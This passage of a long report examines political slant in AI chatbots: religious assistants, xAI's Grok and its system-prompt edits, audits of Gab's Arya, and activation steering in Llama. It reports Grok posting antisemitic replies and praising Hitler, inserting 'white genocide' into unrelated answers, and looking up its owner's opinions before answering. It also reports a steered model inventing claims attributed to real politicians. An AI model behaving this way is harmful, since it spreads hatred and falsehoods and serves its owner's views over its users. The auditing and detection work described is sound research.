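The filtering has drawbacks, because a model learns to reason and to handle many languages from large amounts of varied text, much of which Longbeard leaves out. Sanders said Longbeard might have to settle for six languages instead of twenty, a serious limitation for a company with users in 165 countries. He hoped to finish a third version by the end of 2025. According to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026), Longbeard now plans to launch Ephrem in 2027 as a personal spiritual companion. Even then, Sanders plans for Ephrem to pass questions outside its competence, such as homework questions, to a leading model from a company like OpenAI or Google, and to check whether the answer conflicts with church teaching.

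### Faithful sources and agreeable answers

Sanders defends religious assistants partly because he thinks the alternative is worse. When Magisterium AI handled personal questions poorly, Longbeard considered shutting it down, but decided that its users would only go back to ChatGPT. Sanders also argues that believers who confide in a chatbot need to trust that it will not contradict their faith. Hill made a similar case for Gloo, telling Christianity Today that people will ask AI about parenting and ethics whatever their pastors think, so churches should have tools that reflect their values. Gloo's assistants can also pass a sensitive conversation to a person at the church.

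The magazine's interviewer was not persuaded. A Gloo executive had told her that users of its Christian AI app were "getting more personal than with most pastors", which alarmed her as a parent. She also saw a contradiction in churches that warn members about chatbots and then put one on their own website, where members have good reason to trust it. Hill agreed that such a church has a greater responsibility to test the tool first.

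Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, objects to fitting a chatbot to its users' beliefs. In Five4Faith's *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine*, he describes Gloo's chatbot as a machine "calibrated to tell you what you already think". He warns that a believer may mistake its agreement for divine guidance when it only reflects the settings. He has since extended the objection to conservative chatbots in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, where he calls a worldview installed by prompt a costume.

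Petri's criticism applies most clearly to Gloo's filters for individuals, which the company advertised as a way to make every result reflect "what matters most to you". It applies less well to a church's statement of faith, because a member who privately disagrees with the statement will get answers that contradict their views. Magisterium AI leaves even less room for personal preference. It advised Labenz against taking a hypothetical drug that would give him a thousand healthy years, and it referred him to a priest when he asked to confess his sins.

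A fixed doctrine can still protect users from disagreement. Catholics who oppose women deacons would have welcomed Magisterium AI's answer, and would not have learned from it that the question was disputed. Makers also have a commercial reason to agree with their customers. Labenz noticed that some reviewers of another app, Text With Jesus, complained that it did not represent their faith. Christians disagree about a great deal, so an app that gives everyone the same answers will keep getting these complaints. It could avoid most of them by adjusting its answers to each user.

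## Grok: a comparison case whose maker owns the model

Longbeard is still working to give a model of its own a leading role, but Elon Musk's xAI already runs its chatbot, Grok, on models it pretrained itself. Musk has often complained that Grok's answers are too left-wing. If owning the model leads to deeper differences in values, Grok should differ from its rivals in ways that a system prompt or a list of websites could not produce.

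### What xAI controls

Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and later folded it into his rocket company, SpaceX. According to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026), the unit was called SpaceXAI until October 2026, when Musk said it would become SpaceXSI because Donald Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence". "xAI" here means the business under any of its names.

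xAI trained its first model from scratch in 2023. It has its own data centres, does its own post-training and writes its own system prompts. Musk also controls X, the social network where Grok answers the public and finds much of its material. No supplier can object to xAI's instructions or withdraw the model. But outsiders know little about the training text. When xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in 2024, it described the data only as "a large amount of text data", as the independent researcher Simon Willison noted on his blog.

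The connection to X can affect Grok's answers even if xAI changes nothing. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that Grok was repeating standard arguments about solar cycles and natural variability, partly because it takes in posts from X, where such claims are common.

### Politics by system prompt

Most of the political changes to Grok that outsiders could see in 2025 were edits to its system prompt. In February, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Trump "spread misinformation". The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the edit without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, another employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa. For several hours, Grok brought up the subject when answering unrelated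 questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

Musk's interventions were public. Grok's answer to what most threatened Western civilization was once "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, as WBUR (2025) recounted. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

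Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompts to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Soon afterwards, Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

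### The New York Times comparison

The New York Times measured how these edits changed Grok's answers, using a method described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API. They added the system prompt xAI had used on each date to recreate older versions of the chatbot. If they used the same model throughout, the differences they found came from the prompts alone.

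One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy.

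Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers on social issues had moved further left, widening the gap between subjects. The changes therefore did poorly on breadth, even though xAI could write any instructions it wanted.

xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions. On the same questions, that version's answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Although xAI had spent heavily on training, the public chatbot's rightward lean that July came from a few sentences of instructions of a kind that Gab could have written just as easily.

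This may also help explain why researchers disagree about Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning one of eight. A tester who uses the API without xAI's instructions may get quite different answers from those people see on X. Researchers may also have tested different versions of Grok, since there have been many.

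### The July 2025 incident

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, and said the update was "independent of the underlying language model" and had been active for 16 hours (Firstpost, *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* puts the start at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, so the update was active until about 3 pm the next day.

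xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the problem goes away. It named three instructions, which Willison reproduces. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to repeat the hatred already present in a thread.

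This is a plausible explanation of Grok's behavior, but outsiders could not easily check it. Willison first suspected the "politically incorrect" line in the published prompts, then found that the wording xAI blamed did not appear in them. Babuschkin had earlier said xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

The account also does not explain why the prompt could trigger this behaviour so easily. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change of prompt does not make other companies' models produce racism and praise of Nazis. Willison concluded that even if the prompt had triggered the behaviour, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety than its competitors. xAI could have trained the model to resist such instructions, but either did not or did not do so well enough.

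Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better. The two explanations are compatible if xAI meant the immediate cause of the antisemitic posts and Musk meant the general difficulty of getting the politics he wanted. Musk also complained that avoiding both extremes was "surprisingly hard". xAI's first update after the incident swung Grok's answers sharply to the left, and the company reversed this within days. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July.

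### Why one line can do too much and too little

An instruction changes the odds of each possible answer, so its effect depends on what the odds were before. A simple version is

odds after = odds before × k

where k is larger the more closely the model associates the answer with the instruction. Suppose that an instruction to be politically incorrect multiplies the odds of a right-leaning answer by 8. If the model was evenly divided on a question about business regulation, the chance of a right-leaning answer rises from 50% to 89%. If it gave a right-leaning answer on abortion only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 30%, and most answers are still on the left. A tester who records the usual answer would see a reversal on regulation and no change on abortion.

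The model might praise Hitler in one of every 1,000 replies without the same instruction. The instruction would raise this to 0.8%, or about 800 in 100,000 replies, which few testers would notice in a short trial. If Grok is also told to match the tone of a thread, and the thread is full of admiration for Hitler, the odds might increase by another factor of 100, making the chance about 44%. All these figures are invented, but they show how one set of instructions could leave abortion answers mostly unchanged and still produce frequent praise of Hitler in particular threads.

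The factor k also differs between subjects. People who boast online about offending the politically correct probably write more about race and religion than about the budget deficit, and a model trained on their posts will associate the phrase with those subjects. The instruction isn't limited to the opinions xAI had in mind. By this reasoning, the answers on discrimination should also have moved right, but in the Times's test they did not. Post-training may have made the model's answers on social issues harder to change, or survey questions may leave less room for provocation than an argument on X.

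The "white genocide" episode was a simpler failure, in which the model acted on the added passage even when the user had asked about baseball. In *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Roose that controlling the many subtle answers an AI gives under pressure is "a leading-edge technical problem".

Outsiders can at least detect such edits. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a method that asks a model open-ended questions about politics, religion and society many times, before and after a change of prompt. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers, averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles answers between the batches to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. With Grok 4, the method flagged all 37 altered versions of the system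 prompt and none of the 13 unchanged ones. It detects that the answers have shifted, but a person still has to read them to find out in which direction. Regular testing of this kind could have caught the unpublished instructions of July 2025, though perhaps not within 16 hours.

### Signs of a deeper difference

Some of Grok's behaviour is harder to attribute to a political instruction. Soon after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Willison and others noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but because it also identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

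This is a difference in behavior, since it affects which sources the model consults, and a political questionnaire probably wouldn't detect it. It seems to have been an accidental result of how the model identified itself, not a policy. xAI again responded with a line in the system prompt, which required answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

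Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, offers evidence on a much larger scale. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, and links 1,022 of the politicians to a left–right score based on their votes in Congress. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats show no shift. In one case, Wikipedia reports a signing neutrally, while Grokipedia begins its version with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that rates political text put the probability that the writer supports conservatives near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

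The phrase may well be accurate, so the program was detecting word choice and emphasis, not an error. The slant appeared even though nobody had asked the model for its opinion of these politicians, so Grokipedia's articles go beyond what the Times tested. They do not show whether the slant is in the model's weights, because xAI also writes the instructions for producing the articles.

### What Grok shares with its rivals

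On 30 April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) does not give the amount of output or its subjects. It may have had little effect on Grok's politics if it was mostly mathematics and code, but if it included ordinary conversations, Grok could have learned some of the habits that Musk set out to avoid.

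Without its political instructions, Grok resembles ChatGPT, which would fit this explanation. It would fit equally well with the two companies training their models separately on much the same internet text, or hiring raters with similar tastes.

Grok Bot, the newest product to carry the Grok name, is an agent that carries out tasks on its own computer. It ran only on xAI's models when it launched in August 2026. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk announced in October that it would use "the best back end model for any given task", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk did not specify which tasks would go to which model. When Grok Bot uses Claude, xAI is in much the same position as Trump Media or Gloo, because it relies on a model that another company owns.

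### Retraining in 2026

Musk's remark about garbage in the foundation model implied that the lasting fix was to train a new one on better text. xAI has since trained several. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported in June that Grok 4.5 was based on V9, a foundation model with 1.5 trillion weights, with further training on data from the coding assistant Cursor. Musk also promised models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. At the time, Grok on X still used a model a third the size of V9, so a new foundation model does not reach the public chatbot immediately.

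In August Musk told SpaceX's staff that Grok would learn from the company's internal data, including their work, and called them the AI's "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that he wants to use 25 years of SpaceX data to make Grok 5 the world's best AI engineer. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing.

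Training on rocket designs and computer code will do little to change a model's answers about taxes or abortion. xAI may also have filtered its general training text for political content, as Musk's complaint suggests, but these announcements concern engineering. Repeating the Times's 41 questions on a 2026 Grok model without a system prompt would be a fair test. If its answers had moved well away from those of ChatGPT and Gemini, that would be good evidence that xAI had changed the weights.

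xAI could go much further than any company that rents a model. It could choose every document in the pretraining data, reward conservative answers throughout post-training, and repeat the process until the lean held on subjects nobody had listed. That would take months and might make the model worse at other work, whereas Musk could promise a new system prompt by morning. The Times's results suggest that in July 2025 xAI had mostly taken the quick route. Rozado's second RightWingGPT kept its conservative lean without any political instructions, and Grok did not.

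## Two audits of conservative chatbots, and why they disagree

Two audits of the politics of Gab's chatbot Arya reached conflicting results. A Brookings study from autumn 2025, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, ranked Arya as the most conservative of seven chatbots. In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six models and found that half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The two audits asked different kinds of questions, accessed Arya in different ways and took place more than half a year apart. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and the evidence doesn't completely rule out any of them.

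### Two quizzes in a chat window

Brookings tested ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya and Truth Search AI with two political orientation tests. The Political Compass has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions, some about the parties, and sorts people into groups that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

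The researchers asked each question in a new chat window and collected three answers. They asked for the chatbot's preferences and told it to choose one of the listed options, using wording from Rozado's 2024 study so that they could compare their results with his. When a chatbot refused, they repeated the demand up to five times. They entered its most frequent answer into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed. Because they used the chat window, they tested each product as its customers get it, including any hidden instructions the operator adds.

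Arya answered almost every question conservatively. Pew's quiz classed it as a faith and flag conservative, the group furthest to the right, and on the Political Compass it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both scales. It also rated the Democrats 20 out of 100 and the Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot declined to answer or gave both parties 50. These results partly support Torba's boast, quoted by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, that only Arya consistently tests in the right-wing quadrant. The word "consistently" is harder to defend, because Arya's three answers were not all the same on 34 of the 80 questions Brookings counted, or 42.5% (Brookings presumably treated some of Pew's questions as more than one).

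A chatbot can waver this much and still get a stable score. Suppose that Arya has a usual answer to every question, which it gives with probability p, and a single alternative. The chance that three answers do not all match is then

3p(1 − p) = 0.425

which gives a p of about 0.83. The most frequent of three answers would be the usual one 92% of the time, so the final score would conceal most of the wavering. Some of it may also be trivial, since "agree" and "strongly agree" are different answers on the same side. Brookings acknowledges that its scoring hides inconsistency, which could be a sign that a model has no stable political views.

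Arya also jumbled its answers, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". Brookings mentions this alongside the inconsistency, but it may have a different cause. Both jumbled versions contain all the pieces of the original phrase in the wrong order, which looks more like a fault in the software that displays the text as it arrives than inconsistency in the model's answers.

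Truth Search AI scored as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classified it as "outsider left", even though it cited the same few conservative outlets throughout. The citations often had little to do with the question. Asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting, two on education, and one each on Trump at the United Nations, the January 6th Committee and the Chinese Communist Party. Articles like these give almost no basis for an opinion on the question, so the answer had to come mainly from the underlying model. The result fits the journalists' earlier finding that the source list changed the links much more than the conclusions.

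Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. These results can be consistent, because a model can move a long way to the right and still be left of centre, particularly on a quiz with different questions. Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning and also describes Arya as successfully fine-tuned. Its tests could not establish that fine-tuning was responsible in either case, because a system prompt can produce the same answers. The New York Times had already shifted Grok to the right by changing only the system prompt.

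The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left. Gemini consistently refused, replying that an AI has no political beliefs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered, always with added context. Sonnet 4.5, released during the study, refused much more often, and when it did choose an answer, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary.

### Thirty-word answers through an API

The Post sent open questions to its six models through their APIs. It told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. People then labelled the answers as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, each answered once. For GPT-5.5, 24 answers gave only left-leaning arguments, five gave both sides and one gave only right-leaning arguments.

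| Chatbot | Brookings, autumn 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Left-leaning | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Arya | Most conservative of seven | 50% |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5 often refused | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| Grok | Further right than before on one quiz, "establishment liberal" on the other | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Gemini | Refused | 7% (3.1 Pro) |
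| Truth Search AI | Left-leaning on both quizzes | Not tested |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades in Gallup's polls. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder notes that it was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, namely that this could strengthen the economy.

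Arya's result put it between DeepSeek and Claude, neither of which is marketed as conservative. The Decoder adds that Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the other figure. Half of 30 answers is 15, and no whole number of right-leaning answers makes the ratio 12 to 1, with or without the answers that gave both sides. If the Post meant that Arya leaned left in 12 more answers than it leaned right, the counts could be 15 and 3, but that is a guess. On either reading, Arya seldom made the right-leaning case its maker advertises.

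Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. On trans rights, it gave only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position.

### Choosing an option and writing an answer

The format of the questions alone can change a model's apparent politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on the Political Compass statements in two formats. The models first chose one of the four options, then wrote something longer, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with them when writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement, so the questionnaire may have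 partly measured a habit of agreeing with whatever it proposed.

This could explain a gap between the two audits, but it predicts the wrong direction for Arya. On economic statements, 67% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from left to right, whereas Arya was on the right when it chose options and on the left when it wrote. But neither GPT-3.5 nor Mistral had a conservative layer, and the effect of such a layer may differ between the two formats. Brookings asked for the chatbot's preferences. If Gab's system prompt describes a character with Christian and conservative beliefs, the model may answer such a question as that character. An instruction to avoid the first person may lead the model to write without taking on the character, whose beliefs may then have less effect.

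Small changes in wording within one format also change the score. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the statements instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its position moved from 1.5 to 3.2 points left of centre and from 1.9 to 4.4 points on the libertarian side. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten nearly identical phrasings. Arya's 42.5% comes from repeating identical wording, an easier test, so its answers would probably vary more if the wording changed.

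The lack of a neutral option is another limitation. When the researchers showed ten models the statements and options without requiring a choice, even the most compliant model failed to choose an option about a quarter of the time, and four never chose one. In a sample of the replies that made no choice, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Someone who asks a chatbot whether taxes on the wealthy should rise does not normally order it to pick "agree" or "disagree", so a tester who insists on a choice discards the response that a user would most often have seen.

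There is still a case for these tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass because its experiments involve millions of answers, and generating a short essay for each would take far too much computing. It also relies on Rozado's 2024 finding that a model usually leans in the same direction on different questionnaires. That was true of Arya and Truth Search AI in the Brookings study, but Grok's two results show the risk of relying on one quiz.

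OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a small part of how people use chatbots. The company applied its own evaluation to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. This does not contradict the Post's 80%, because OpenAI's estimate covers all answers, including recipes, homework and computer code, while the Post asked only about politics. Brookings objects that OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its 500 test prompts for outsiders to repeat the work.

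Open-ended tests also give conflicting results. The evaluation firm Vetto used simulated users of varied political views to argue persistently with models, and checked whether the models held their position and avoided endorsing a side. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini had been the most balanced model in the Post's test. Giving both sides in a short answer is apparently a poor guide to how a model behaves once a user starts to argue.

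Ratings by ordinary people rank the models differently again. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, among models released by late summer 2025, raters considered Grok the most left-wing on contentious questions. At about the same time, Brookings was finding that Grok had shifted to the right. Grok could have moved right and still been the most left-wing model, or the raters may have seen a version without xAI's political instructions.

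Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. By that standard, the first audit shows at most that Arya chose conservative options in Gab's chat window in autumn 2025.

### What the Post's instructions did

A critic of the Post's method later reran the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the instructions step by step. Two newer models labelled the answers, and one of them had matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels.

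| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication, all instructions kept | About the same | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The effect of the word limit is easy to understand, because a model with 30 words has little room for a second side. The other instructions had a surprisingly large effect, although none mentioned politics. One told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspected that the word "essay" led the model to argue for one side. In a further experiment, versions without the word seemed to reduce the slant, though the difference was within the margin of error.

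The fringe questions were those on which most of one party's supporters rejected the answer the Post had assigned to them. Few Republicans want to conquer territory for its resources or ban labour unions, so a model that opposes both is hardly taking the Democratic side. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Based on the percentages, 11 of the 30 questions appear to have failed this test and to have produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers in the version without instructions, which had five answers per question.

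With these questions removed, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers to the other 19, but under stricter scoring 72.6% of the answers still showed at least some preference for the left. The equivalent figure for Claude was 29.5%. The Post's labels would count an answer as balanced even if it described two positions fairly and then recommended one. The stricter scores also depend on the judgment of language models. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who has used large surveys to study how people perceive slant, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that an AI cannot yet predict those perceptions accurately.

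The replication did not include Arya, so it only puts limits on the corrected figure. Arya gave about 15 left-only answers, and anywhere from none to 11 of them could have been to fringe questions. It therefore gave left-only answers to about 4 to 15 of the 19 mainstream questions. A Christian conservative who opposes wars of conquest would have counted as left-leaning on at least one question.

The Post's method still does not easily explain why Arya gave so few right-leaning arguments. A 30-word limit pushes a model to pick a side. If Gab's conservative instructions had been working normally, the limit should have made Arya look more conservative than it does in ordinary use, just as it made GPT-5.5 look more left-wing.

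### Which Arya answered

The instructions may therefore have been missing or had little effect. In 2025, xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the public chatbot's political instructions, and Gab may do the same with Arya. Brookings used the paid website, where Gab controls everything the model receives before the question, while the Post used the API, where customers write part of that input.

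Gab's documentation does not specify whether a customer's system prompt is added to Gab's own instructions or replaces them. Gab AI's *pi-gab-ai* (2026), published in May, connects Gab's models to Pi, a program for running AI agents. It lists Arya among several models, including GPT-5.5, and describes Gab's API as compatible with OpenAI's, whose request format has a place for the customer's system prompt. If that prompt replaces Gab's instructions, the Post removed the ones stating Arya's values when it sent a prompt asking for short answers in plain English.

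Replacement would explain the result well if Arya's conservatism comes from a system prompt. It would explain much less if Gab had trained conservative views into the weights, because those views would have remained, as they did in Rozado's second RightWingGPT. The Post's finding is therefore some evidence that Gab relied on instructions or a light fine-tune, contrary to what Brookings assumed.

That inference depends on the underlying model being the same in both audits, and Gab may have changed it between them. Gab AI's App Store listing advertises access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and others, with an "intent engine" that picks a model for each request, but it does not identify the model behind Arya. The listing weakens one argument for an open-weight model, that a company dropped by so many suppliers would avoid closed ones. Gab evidently buys access to several closed models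 already, so Arya might run on one too.

Nobody has established the cause. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue chatted with Arya as users and rated most of its replies as high-risk, which suggests that the version people chat with had not turned into an ordinary assistant. But their prompts concerned hatred of particular groups, and a chatbot could accept the premises of such prompts while arguing for a public health service.

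Four short runs would probably settle it. A tester would put the Post's questions and the Political Compass to Arya, both on the website and through the API, in the same week:

| | Political Compass | The Post's open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Right-leaning in 2025 | No published result |
| API | No published result | Left-leaning in 2026 |

If Arya's answers in both formats were conservative on the website and left-leaning through the API, the route would explain the audits' disagreement. If its answers through both routes were conservative on the quiz and left-leaning on the open questions, the format would explain it. Left-leaning results in all four combinations of route and format would point to a new model or new instructions since 2025. Running the API tests with and without the Post's system prompt would show whether customers' instructions displace Gab's. With 92 items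 asked five times each, the experiment would need fewer than 3,000 short answers.

Until someone does this, a developer who pays for Arya through the API cannot assume that its opinions will match those of the chatbot on Gab's website.

### The products on the four tests of depth

The audits, supplemented by the earlier tests of Truth Search AI and Grok, provide enough evidence to score the three products roughly on breadth, consistency, persistence and conduct.

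| | Truth Search AI | Arya | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | No conservative lean found | Wide in the chat window, narrow at best through the API | Uneven between subjects |
| Consistency | No figure published | Poor on single questions, fairly stable in total score | Results differ between quizzes |
| Persistence | None expected without the source list | Unknown, with some evidence that it is low | Low in 2025, with a possible exception in 2026 |
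| Conduct | Cites a few conservative outlets | Rates the parties when most rivals decline | Not tested in either audit |

Arya's score for breadth is probably too high. The Political Compass has a respectable 62 statements, but they cover the economy, religion, sex, and views on one's country and society, which are the subjects anyone writing a conservative system prompt would think of first. Neither audit included a question on a subject that Gab was unlikely to have mentioned in its prompt, such as the history of trade unions.

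For Grok, the Post's test is a rough version of the experiment that would show whether xAI has changed the model itself. It used a 2026 model through an API, which did not include xAI's political instructions in 2025. Most of Grok's answers resembled those of other chatbots, as they had in 2025, but its answer on trans rights was purely right-leaning. That is new for a social issue, since Grok's answers on social issues had leaned left in the Times's test even with the political instructions in place. The Decoder takes it as a sign that someone deliberately intervened on certain topics. If the API still has no political instructions, the intervention was probably made in training, which would mean the weights changed. However, the evidence is one answer to one question, and xAI could have added instructions to the API since 2025.

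There is little evidence about the chatbots' conduct. Arya differs in what it refuses, since it readily rates the two parties, and Truth Search AI differs in what it treats as evidence, as its citations show. Neither audit included writing two opposing speeches, judging a pair of studies or spending money, and a 30-word answer could not have revealed much about how a chatbot would do any of these. Since May 2026, Gab's customers have been able to run Arya as an agent inside Pi, where it can execute code as well as answer questions. They use the API version, which argued mostly from the left.

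## What prompts and training change inside a model

Dennis Petri, the critic of Gloo's chatbot, declined an invitation to help train a conservative one and explained why in Christian Daily International in July 2026. He wrote that anyone can tell a general chatbot to answer only as a conservative, a Marxist or a medieval Scholastic, and that a worldview supplied by a system prompt is "a costume". The audits of Arya give his view some support, because the chatbot chose conservative answers in one but argued mostly from the left in the other.

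Petri's comparison implies that instructions leave the underlying model unchanged and that any model can take on any outlook. Researchers can test both claims. The comparison may also apply to fewer cases than he thought. The people who invited him wanted to train a chatbot, and he drew the same conclusion about training as about prompting, but experiments suggest that the two differ a good deal.

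### Measuring partisanship in the activations

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps, called layers. In symbols,

h = f<sub>θ</sub>(text)

where h is the list at a given layer and θ is the model's weights. A system prompt changes the text, and fine-tuning changes θ. Either way h changes, and with it the probabilities of the next token. Petri is right that a prompt leaves the weights alone, but it alters the model's internal calculations for as long as it stays in the conversation.

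To measure partisanship in h, researchers look for a direction, which is another list of numbers (ω) with a length of 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection of h onto ω, which serves as a partisan score. Real lists have thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example:

h = (2, 1, 2)

ω = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

score = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0

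Suppose positive scores are Republican. Subtracting 2.0 times ω from h removes the partisan part and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has a score of 0. The third number, which might have to do with grammar, stays the same. To strengthen the lean instead, a researcher adds a multiple of ω. Because h has a length of 3, a push of 20% of that length adds 0.6 times ω, which gives (2.36, 1.48, 2) and a score of 2.6. The model then continues its calculation from the altered list. If its text changes as expected, ω does more than correlate with partisanship.

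Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, searched for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version of a small open-weight model from Meta. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labelled with the author's party, Tam trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the party from the layer's 4,096 activations. In the first few layers the probes did little better than guessing, but from layer 14 onwards they separated the parties well. At layer 18, the probe scored the Republican tweet higher in about 94% of random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the gap suggests that the activations contain more partisan information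 than the model's answers do.

Tam then altered layer 18 while the model completed 150 sentences on contested subjects. When the change pushed the model to the left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with text about fairer and more effective health care. When the change pushed it to the right, the completion called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the phrase, along with a claim about a specific tax increase, to a Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for such statements, which the model had made up and attributed to real people on the matching side.

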